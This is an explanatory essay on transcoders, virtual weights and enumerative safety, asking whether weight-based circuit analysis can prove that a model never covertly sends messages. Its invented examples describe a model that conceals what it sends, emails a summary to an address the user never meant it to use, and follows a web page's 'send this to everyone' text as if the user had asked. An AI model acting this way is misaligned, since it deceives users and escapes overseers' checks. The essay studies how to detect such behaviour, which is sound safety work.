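# Can weight-based circuit analysis support safety claims that hold for every input?

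## Features, transcoders and the weights between them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to describe the calculations inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. Many of its experiments run a model on some text and record what happens inside. Weight-based circuit analysis starts instead from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same whatever text the model later receives. If the weights alone showed which internal properties can influence which others, the finding would cover texts that nobody has tried, and some researchers hope to base safety claims on that. The method needs a way to divide a model into nameable parts and read off the connections between them, which a tool called a transcoder offers.

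### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms that much later work uses. Every layer computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result back to it. The running total, called the residual stream, is at any depth the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far.

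Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention head computes how much to draw from each earlier token (the attention pattern), then linearly transforms those tokens' vectors and adds them, weighted by this pattern, to the current token's vector. MLP layers process each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer then adds a weighted sum of its neurons' outputs to the stream.

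Layers communicate only by adding to and reading from a shared total, so any two layers are in effect directly connected, even with many layers between them. The connection is the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights.

### Features and superposition

Researchers study connections between features rather than neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a direction in the model's internal state that represents one recognisable property of the text, such as "this is a surname" or "this is inside brackets".

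Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* one way that neurons come to mix several features. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five) it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of its neighbours (interference), but this does little harm when features seldom occur together. Large models have a great deal of room for superposition because, although a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of *nearly* perpendicular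 directions grows exponentially with *n*.

How well a stored feature can be recovered depends on the readout. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) study the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer. Transcoders have a nonlinear step of this kind.

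### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP layer. It has far more units than the stream has dimensions, and training pushes it to use only a few at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with two equations, where *x* is the vector that enters the MLP layer:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

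Each unit is a feature with two vectors of its own. Its encoder vector is a row of $W_{enc}$, the direction it reads from, and its decoder vector is a column of $W_{dec}$, the direction it writes to. The dot product of the encoder vector with *x*, plus a bias, is the feature's pre-activation. The ReLU turns that into the activation, which says how strongly the feature fires. The transcoder then scales every decoder vector by its feature's activation and adds them all up. Training minimises

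$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises any difference from the real layer's output. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most features inactive on any one token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them.

The sparse autoencoder, an older tool, has the same two equations but learns to reproduce its own input. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), autoencoders extract features from static activations, while transcoders follow how features arise between a layer's input and its output.

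The change of target does not seem to make features harder to understand. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Their transcoders also matched or beat autoencoders in accuracy at equal sparsity on three small models, but Shi and colleagues point out that the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of these tools, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may explain some of the disagreement.

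Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the stream at one layer but write to that layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's output is therefore a sum over every layer up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

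Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′. A JumpReLU replaces the plain ReLU and outputs zero unless the pre-activation exceeds a threshold. The training loss sums the squared errors of all layers and again adds a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations. Models often strengthen the same property layer after layer, and a separate transcoder at each layer has to learn that property again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token. The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped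 for transcoders.

### Splitting a connection into two factors

An invented network with a three-dimensional residual stream is small enough to check by hand. In its first layer, transcoder feature C fires on text about concealing something. In its third layer, feature S fires when the model is about to issue a command that sends a message. We want to know how much C affects S.

Suppose the stream enters the first MLP layer as (0, 5, 0). C has the encoder vector (0, 1, 0) and a bias of −1, so its pre-activation is 5 − 1 = 4, and so is its activation. Its decoder vector is (0.5, 2, 0). C therefore adds 4 × (0.5, 2, 0) = (2, 8, 0) to the stream, and that amount is still part of the total at layer three. S has the encoder vector (1, 0, 2). The share of S's pre-activation that comes directly from C is

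(1, 0, 2) · (2, 8, 0) = 2

The same sum can be grouped differently:

4 × [(0.5, 2, 0) · (1, 0, 2)] = 4 × 0.5 = 2

Only the 4 depends on the text, because the 0.5 comes from two vectors that have not changed since training ended. On a text where C fires at 10, the second factor is still 0.5, so C's share is 5.

Dunefsky and colleagues derive the general rule in a few steps. A later feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, plus a bias. The stream is a sum, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so each earlier layer's share can be looked at alone. For an earlier MLP layer, one puts the transcoder's output in place of the real output. This is the only approximate step. The transcoder's output is itself a sum of decoder vectors times activations (plus a constant), so the share splits again into one term per feature:

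$$\underbrace{z_C(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_C \cdot e_S)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Here $d_C$ is C's decoder vector and $e_S$ is S's encoder vector. The fixed factor is the virtual weight from C to S. It is the same kind of product as the 2021 one, but between two named features.

In a cross-layer transcoder, C writes at more than one layer before S reads, so the virtual weight depends on the sum of C's decoder vectors for those layers. If C wrote (0.3, 1, 0) at layer one and (0.2, 1, 0) at layer two, the sum would again be (0.5, 2, 0) and the virtual weight would again be 0.5.

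### Why autoencoders around an MLP give no fixed weight

Sparse autoencoders, the older tool, can be used to measure how features before an MLP layer affect features after it, but the results apply only to the texts tested. This approach places one autoencoder before the layer and another after it. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the limitation with Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one text finds that a Polish-surname feature before the layer is important for making some feature after it fire. The experiment doesn't show whether an English-surname feature would also make it fire, or whether there are texts where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later feature is not.

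The connection between the two features is hard to summarize because it runs through the MLP's own neurons. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(*p* + *q* − 2), where *p* is the activation of the Polish-surname feature and *q* that of some other feature. When *q* = 0, raising *p* from 0 to 1 has no effect, because the neuron's input is still negative. When *q* = 2, the same rise increases the neuron's output from 0 to 1. The strength of the connection is therefore 0 on one text and 1 on another, so no single number describes it. A real feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own switching point. Averaging over many texts gives one number for that collection, but we can't tell from it how much the connection matters on any one text.

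A transcoder also contains a ReLU, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses why this nonlinearity is harmless when the MLP's is a problem. The paper's answer is that a transcoder's units are themselves the features. The ReLU acts within a feature, turning its pre-activation into its activation, and the step from one feature's activation to the next one's pre-activation involves no nonlinearity. MLP neurons also have fixed virtual weights between them, but a weight between two neurons that each respond to many unrelated things explains very little.

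Dunefsky and colleagues studied a layer-8 feature in GPT-2 small under a rule that forbade them to look at the text that made it fire. One of its inputs was a layer-6 feature of unknown meaning. Two of the largest virtual weights into that layer-6 feature from layer 0 came from a feature for Eastern European surnames (its top tokens included "kowski" and "chenko") and one for English surnames ("Burnett", "Hawkins"), so it looked like a general surname detector. The researchers had labeled the layer-0 features from weights too, by multiplying each feature's encoder vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. From this and other clues, such as years and opening brackets, they guessed that the layer-8 feature fires on semicolons inside citations, and the texts, once uncovered, supported the guess. The researchers also relied on activations, which they had used on the hidden prompts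 to find the features worth examining.

### Feature graphs and attribution graphs

Such connections can be drawn as a feature graph or an attribution graph. A feature graph contains every feature once, joins each pair by its virtual weight, and can be drawn without running the model. An attribution graph describes one prompt. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, its nodes are the features active at each token, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge is an activation times a weight and includes effects that pass through attention, with the attention pattern held fixed. In the invented network, the edge from C to S is 0.5 in the feature graph. In the attribution graph for a prompt where C has an activation of 4 and S is also active, the direct part of that edge is 2, and if C is inactive, the graph has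 no such edge.

The main attribution graph in "Circuit Tracing" explains only how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", using features that promote the first letter of each word. The paper also graphs features for two-digit addition, where the weights show general rules. For example, a feature for "one number ends in 6, the other in 9" directly promotes answers that end in 5. To keep the graph readable, the paper includes only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible addition prompts. The choice of features therefore depends on those prompts, although the weights between them do not.

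Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, draw the same contrast for image models, between a global circuit (fur texture to four-legged animal to dog) and the circuit for a single picture. They call the global circuit input-invariant. The virtual weights they start from are input-invariant, but they then multiply each weight by how often its two features fire together on a dataset, so the finished graph depends on the pictures in that dataset.

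A complete feature graph can have over 100 times as many weights as the model has parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines a public cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. The transcoder has 32,768 features in each of 16 layers. That makes 120 pairs of layers with about 1.07 billion feature pairs each, or roughly 129 billion virtual weights. The ratio is similar in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note on a one-layer transformer, where writing out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million.

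### What "input-invariant" covers

The virtual weight is the same on every input. Its importance is not. Give S a bias of −3 and a second source, a first-layer feature R that fires when the user has asked for a message to be sent. With the decoder vector (0, 1, 1), R has a virtual weight of 2 to S. If nothing else in the stream bears on S, four texts might look like this:

| Text | C fires at | R fires at | S's pre-activation | S fires at | S without C |
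|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight from C to S is 0.5 in every row, but C's effect varies. It has no effect on the first text, determines whether S fires on the second, only strengthens S on the third and is not involved in the fourth. As Ge and colleagues point out, if an earlier feature was a main cause of a later one on one input, it will probably be a main cause again when it fires on other inputs, unless features with negative weights counteract it. In some designs, whether S fires can also depend on features that have no connection to it. The transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, make features compete across layers for a limited number of active places.

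The virtual weight also describes only the direct route from C to S, through the residual stream at a single token. C can also affect S through intermediate features, or through attention heads, which carry its output to other tokens in amounts that vary with the text. And because the weight belongs to the transcoder, it describes the original model only as far as the transcoder resembles the layer it replaces, as Shi and colleagues stress.

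Some facts about that direct route, though, hold for every input. Activations are never negative, so the sign of a virtual weight determines whether the direct effect raises or lowers the pre-activation. With a virtual weight of 0.5, C can directly raise S's pre-activation but cannot lower it. If the virtual weight is exactly zero, C's direct contribution to S is zero on every input.

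## Stating a safety claim that covers every input

A direct contribution of zero on every input is a guarantee, but a very narrow one. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants a broader claim, such as "this model will never secretly send a message". The usual evidence for that is a long run of tests in which the model behaved well.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a team draws N prompts at random, runs the model on each and sees no failures. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^N. The team can't rule out every *p* above zero, but it can rule out any *p* that would have made a clean record unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% gives

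$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. At 95% confidence, then, 10,000 clean tests put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. Getting the bound down to one in a billion takes three billion tests without a single failure.

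The bound also covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the tests. A model might misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase that appears in one in ten million of these prompts. Ten thousand tests would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The 3/N bound would still hold, because failures are that rare among prompts drawn this way, but a user who knows the phrase could make the model fail every time.

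Deception adds another difficulty, because a developer who builds a detector for it must also test the detector. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a detector would work on real strategic deception without examples that researchers are reasonably confident in.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) puts the general problem in logical notation. A program P is safe if

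$$\forall x\, \forall s\; \neg\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

or in words, if for every input *x* and every number of steps *s*, no violation occurs. Logicians call a "for all" statement of this kind Π₁. One violation refutes it, while no finite list of passed tests covers every input. The paper compares a system that has passed all its tests, but for which nobody has derived the safety statement, to a lucky guesser. It does allow for an easier case. If the paths through a system are finite in number and someone can list them, checking the list is enough, and the risk that remains is that the list doesn't match the deployed system.

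A language model with a limited context length has a finite number of inputs, but far too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of exactly 100 tokens. Some researchers prove results for a whole region of inputs at once, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does for circuits. Another idea is to go through a much shorter list, such as the features of a transcoder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

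### Enumerative safety

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues explain that they cared about superposition because they wanted confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and it was unclear how to show this. The most promising route they saw was to identify every feature, which would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". Researchers could then make claims about every feature, and so perhaps show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. Elhage and colleagues also hoped to catch "unknown unknowns", because an auditor who examines every feature doesn't have to guess in advance what to look for.

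Superposition makes it hard to state a safety claim that covers every input because it makes a model's features hard to list. If every neuron represented one feature, researchers could list the features by going through the neurons. Without superposition, they could also find features by identifying one direction, removing it from the data, and looking for the next. When directions overlap, removing one also removes part of the others.

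In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues write that they expect models that need to represent the world to represent its unsavoury parts too. A model that can summarise a spy novel or spot a phishing email, for example, presumably has some internal representation of deceit. So although a complete list of features would make it easy to show that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, they suggest a subtler claim: "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". Checking this claim means using virtual weights to examine how those features connect to the circuits. They also warn that an explanation fitted to a narrow range of inputs is unlikely to be enough, since a useful safety claim has to hold on inputs unlike the training data.

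Olah (2023), who co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams*. Olah wants to be able to claim that "a model will never lie", and notes that this is unusual for machine learning, which normally deals in averages over a distribution rather than the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. The task might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures matter, but Olah finds it very unclear how to define that formally. A complete set of features might supply "a hook to enumerate over", if researchers could both undo superposition and scale their methods to the largest models. Millions of features are too many to read one by one, so Olah also hopes that they fall into families, such as "token X in language Y", which people could understand as a group. Olah calls the plan for using a complete feature set "vague" and "highly speculative".

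The name "enumerative safety" also goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its list of contributions credits Nelson Elhage with recognising the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei with articulating it further. Sharkey (2023) used the term in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, but worried that the number of features might grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so that nobody could list them. Sharkey proposed instead to understand how a layer builds its features from a smaller set, much as a programmer can understand a program from its code without going through every possible run. Later that year, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described enumerative safety in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as the ambition to explain a model through a complete list of its features and so guarantee that it won't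 behave dangerously.

At least one later account, *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), omits the footnote's caution. It describes a strategy in which a model counts as safe if all of its features are safe and desirable for the task, and as unsafe if even one is harmful or has unknown behaviour. Taken literally, this standard would fail any model that can recognise a phishing email or that has a single feature nobody can explain.

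Others doubt the strategy in any form. In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team questions whether there is a complete catalogue of understandable features to check. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the review from November 2026, recommends treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. It adds that people commonly assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but that this assumption is largely untested.

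### No feature, no connection, no pathway, no behaviour

"The model has no deception circuit" can mean at least four different claims. The closer a claim is to what a deployer wants to know, the harder it is to establish.

The least ambitious claim is that the model has no feature for concealment, based on a search of the feature labels that finds none. In a capable model, an empty search more likely means that the list is incomplete or a label is wrong. Even if no such feature exists, the model might still keep something from a user through features for brevity, politeness and changing the subject, none of which anyone would label "concealment".

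A different claim is that C exists but has no direct connection to S. A single dot product is enough to check this for every input.

One could also claim that no pathway of any length leads from C to S, including those through attention heads and other features. In the public transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of 32,768 features, a path from a feature in the first layer to one in the last can pass through at most one feature in each of the 14 layers between. That allows about 10^63 paths at a single token. A bound can add these up layer by layer, so nobody would have to check them one at a time. But as Ameisen and colleagues note, features that share a residual stream are all connected to some degree, so "no pathway" is hardly ever literally true. The claim therefore has to limit how much all pathways together can change S.

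The most ambitious claim is that the model never conceals what it sends. This is a claim about behaviour, which no node in the feature graph represents. Features other than C might drive S in exactly the situations that worry us, or the model might send a message by a route that doesn't involve S. Researchers also have to define the behaviour. Smith and Chughtai discuss work that looks at lying instead of deception, and defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. That definition is more precise, but it requires a way to find out what a model believes. Olah hopes that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits.

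### A claim about concealment and sending

The invented network from the previous section can show what a claim about all pathways involves. It needs more realistic dimensions, so let the residual stream have 4,096 of them instead of three. C (concealment) and S (the send command) stay in the first and third layers, but the virtual weight between them is now 0.02. All of these numbers are invented, and so is the claim:

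*On every input, removing C changes S's pre-activation by at most 3.*

"Removing C" means setting its activation to zero at every token and recomputing everything after it. The change in S therefore includes C's effects through other features and through attention.

The limit of 3 would need its own justification. In the earlier table of four texts, C added only 2 to S's pre-activation on the second text, but that switched S on because R had already brought S close to firing. A limit on C's influence makes C harmless only if nothing else ever brings S that close to firing, or if it doesn't matter when C switches S on.

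The direct route is the easy part. To bound it, we need to know how strongly C can fire. Before a layer reads the stream, many models normalise it by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The squares of the 4,096 entries then average 1, so they add up to 4,096, and the vector has length √4,096 = 64 whatever the text. C's encoder vector has length 1, and C has no bias. Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths,

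$$z_C(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_C \cdot x) \le 1 \times 64 = 64$$

and C's direct contribution to S is at most 64 × 0.02 = 1.28.

The model normalises the stream again before S reads it, which divides C's contribution by a number that depends on the text. For now, we leave this out by fixing the number at 1.

C reaches 64 only if the stream points exactly along its encoder vector, and probably no text makes that happen. In a test on 10,000 prompts, C might never fire above 12, so its largest direct effect in that test would be 0.24. The bound of 1.28 is more than five times as large, but it also covers texts that nobody has thought of, including any that an attacker has optimised to make C fire as strongly as possible.

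### What still has to be true

The direct route uses 1.28 of the allowed 3, which leaves 1.72 for everything else. The full claim needs five more premises.

- The feature list is complete. If the model represents concealment with several features, a bound on C alone misses the others. Suppose there are six of them, with perpendicular encoder vectors of length 1 and the same weight of 0.02 to S. They all read the same vector of length 64, so they can't all fire at 64 together, but their activations can add up to 64 × √6 ≈ 157. Their combined direct effect can then reach 3.1, which is already over the limit.

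- Small connections are harmless. C has weak connections to thousands of other features, and some of those have strong connections to S. Say that a second-layer feature M fires only when its pre-activation exceeds a threshold of 5, as a JumpReLU allows, and that on some text it would stand at 4.99 without C. A push of 0.02 from C takes it to 5.01, and its activation jumps from 0 to 5.01. If M's virtual weight to S is 1, S's pre-activation rises by 5.01.

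- Attention has a bounded effect. As a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, explains, transcoders read and write at one token position only, so all influence between features at different positions goes through attention. If the text about concealment comes at token 10 and the send command at token 200, the virtual weight of 0.02 doesn't describe any of C's influence on S. C can also alter the attention pattern itself, and with it what other tokens contribute.

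- The error is bounded. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce can carry information about concealment, and in later layers it can change when someone removes C.

- The replacement is faithful. The original model has no unit called C that anyone could switch off. The nearest equivalent is to subtract C's decoder vector, times its activation, from the output of the first MLP layer. The original and the replacement model might respond quite differently to that, even if they produce the same text when left alone.

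Small connections, attention and error each use up some of the 1.72 margin, so each needs a number. The margin can't make up for a lack of completeness or faithfulness. If the list is missing a concealment feature, or if the original model works by other steps, the sum can be well below 3 and still measure the wrong thing.

### The parallelogram constraint

*Circuit Tracing* contains a statement about all inputs that does go through, with a proof of a few lines. It came out of the work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues consider a feature that fires, or doesn't, on a sum such as 1 + 4, and assume that its pre-activation *h* is a term that depends on the first number, plus a term that depends on the second, plus a constant:

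$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

For any four numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, it follows that

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)$$

because both sides are equal to *u(x)* + *u(z)* + *v(y)* + *v(w)* + 2*c*. Now suppose that the feature is active on *x* + *y* and on *z* + *w*. Both terms on the left are then above the feature's threshold, so the two on the right can't both be at or below it. The feature must also be active on *x* + *w* or on *z* + *y*. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

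A feature meant to fire exactly when two numbers sum to 5 has to fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If its pre-activation is 2 on each of these, then its pre-activations on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 also add up to 4. At least one of them must be 2 or more, so the feature also fires on a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in general in one step from the two numbers. An intermediate step has to come first, and the researchers found features that perform it, such as the one for "one number ends in 6, the other in 9".

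The proof holds for any values of *u* and *v*, so it applies to whatever weights training produces. It doesn't depend on the other features in the list or on whether this one is labelled correctly. It does require a pre-activation that splits into one term per number. For that, the attention patterns and normalisation denominators have to stay the same across all four sums, and no earlier feature can already have combined the two numbers.

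Fixing the attention pattern is a strong assumption, because a real attention head can compare two names. How much the head draws from an earlier token depends on both that token and the current one, so a feature that reads the head's output can fire only when the names match. If the pattern were fixed across texts that mention two people, the same proof would show that no feature can detect a match in one step, because a feature that fires on "Ann, Ann" and "Bob, Bob" would also have to fire on "Ann, Bob" or "Bob, Ann".

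## Checking that the feature list is complete and correctly labelled

The bound of 1.28 on C's direct effect on S depends on two vectors, not on their labels. It supports a claim about concealment only if the transcoder has a feature for every kind of concealment that matters, and C fires on concealment in texts nobody has examined as well as in those used to label it. Either condition can hold without the other.

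### Concepts too rare to get a feature

A dictionary (the set of features that an autoencoder or transcoder learns) tends to lack features for things that rarely appear in its training text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

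They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name occurs in text. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features were live, meaning they fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance.

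If prompts average 100 tokens, the odd phrase that appears in one prompt in ten million and makes a model misbehave occurs about once in a billion tokens. By the rule above, the 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than thirty times too small to have a feature for the phrase. The rule comes from one layer of one model and may not apply exactly to transcoders, but an attacker can always choose a rarer phrase.

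Studies of other kinds of model have found similar gaps. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an autoencoder for bird photographs learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies autoencoders to vectors from AlphaEarth, a model of satellite data. It counts a class as covered if at least one feature can pick it out modestly better than chance. Of 159 reference classes, the raw vectors covered 151 and the autoencoders covered between 111 and 146, so some information was harder to find in the features than in the raw vectors.

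Making the dictionary bigger can also make it look more complete than it is. In the bird study, even untrained autoencoders matched the human annotations better as they grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because a larger set of random features is more likely to include one that fits a given concept by chance.

Some gaps would remain however large the dictionary became. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, training on reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose concealment and urgency have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and always appear together at equal strength in the training text. The data contain only multiples of (1, 1), so a single feature that writes (1, 1) reproduces them perfectly and is sparser than using two separate features. On a later text with concealment but no urgency,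 the true vector is (1, 0). If the merged feature reads both directions equally, it fires at half strength and writes (0.5, 0.5), which captures only half the concealment and adds urgency that the text doesn't contain.

Mathematicians know conditions under which a sparse description is unique, for example that no two feature directions are too similar. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn meet such conditions.

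### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary also divides up the features of a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. A feature that was active on some of the prompts might represent one kind of context that calls for "during", but no single feature could be labelled *the* "during" feature.

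Concealment might split in the same way. Split features tend to point in similar directions, so their worst-case combined effect is larger than that of the six perpendicular features considered earlier. Suppose that eleven concealment features each have a virtual weight of 0.02 to S, and that their encoder vectors have length 1 and are almost parallel. All eleven could then fire near 64 at once, with a combined direct effect of nearly 11 × 1.28 ≈ 14, which exceeds the claim's limit of 3.

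Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires on them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

The sparsity penalty encourages training to produce a "Los Angeles" feature that includes "US city", and a "US city" feature that doesn't activate on Los Angeles. Suppose that, for a token about Los Angeles, the dictionary has to write "US city" and "Los Angeles" at strength 1 each, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features with decoder vectors of length 1 have a total activation of 2. One feature with a decoder vector of the same length, pointing halfway between the two directions, can write both with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller.

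In the same way, C might represent "concealment, except in emails", because a more specific feature activates on emails instead. C's virtual weight to S could be 0.02 while the email feature's is 2. The bound on C would be correct on every input, but it would not cover the cases where concealment is most likely to lead to a message.

A smaller transcoder may give more general features, but it captures less of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues mostly group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They also mention Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that general features can be kept alongside specific ones.

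### Whether a complete list exists

The Google DeepMind researcher who doubts enumerative safety also questions whether there is a complete set of features to find. The assumption in question is the strong feature hypothesis, roughly that everything a network represents is a direction, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. The researcher accepts as well supported the weaker claim that networks represent *many* things as directions. Finding thousands of clear features is evidence for the weaker claim, but it doesn't show that networks represent everything this way.

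One argument is that there may be no natural size at which the feature list is complete. If a model stores colour and shape separately, with three possible values for each, six features describe it. A larger dictionary could instead learn nine, one for each combination such as "red circle", and a large enough one could learn a feature for every example in its training data. These longer lists would not describe the model any better.

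A calculation can also use quantities that have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which is a well-defined variable but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who tried to label the counter by looking at the texts that give it a high value would probably fail.

The argument that matters most for safety is that a system can behave as if it had a goal or a rule without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations rated it higher. The program then contains the decision, but perhaps no separate representation of the reasons for it. Most animals pursue reproductive success through many separate behaviours without representing that goal internally. If a model were deceptive in this way, a search for its deception feature would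 find nothing, or would find only the feature it uses to understand deception in text, such as the plot of a spy novel.

Features that are harmless on their own could cause harm together. In an invented example, S has a bias of −3, and three features each add 1.2 to its pre-activation when they fire. Their labels are "the user has stopped replying", "the summary is finished" and "an email address appears above". If any two fire, the pre-activation is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 and S stays off. If all three fire, it is 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, and the model emails the summary to an address that the user never meant it to use. C is at zero throughout, and the claim that C barely affects S is true, but the user doesn't know that the email was sent.

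### Working backwards from the action

The best reply is that a claim about one action may not need a complete list of features, or any feature for concealment. However the model decides, it has to issue the command. The DeepMind researcher grants something close to this about AlphaZero, saying that some variable presumably corresponds to the choice of move, even if none corresponds to the reasons for it. An auditor could therefore start at S and work backwards. The claim would then be "S never fires unless the user has asked for a message" instead of "concealment doesn't lead to sending".

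In the invented network, the auditor would set R, the feature for such a request, to zero and try to show that everything else together can't add 3 to S's pre-activation. The attempt would fail because the three harmless features together add 3.6, so the auditor would detect the problem even if nobody had a word for what the combination does.

That makes the task smaller, but "everything else" still includes weak contributions from thousands of features, whatever attention carries in, and whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The "during" test also suggests that features for producing a particular output are especially likely to split, so there may be many versions of S. An auditor can avoid the splitting problem by using the model's own score for the token that begins a send command, because the direction for that score comes from the original model rather than from a dictionary.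 But the model might have other ways to send something, such as writing a script that does it.

The claim also depends on R's label being correct. If R fires both when the user asks for a message and when a web page the model is reading contains the words "send this to everyone", then S can satisfy the claim on every input and still respond to an instruction that didn't come from the user.

### Labels taken from examples

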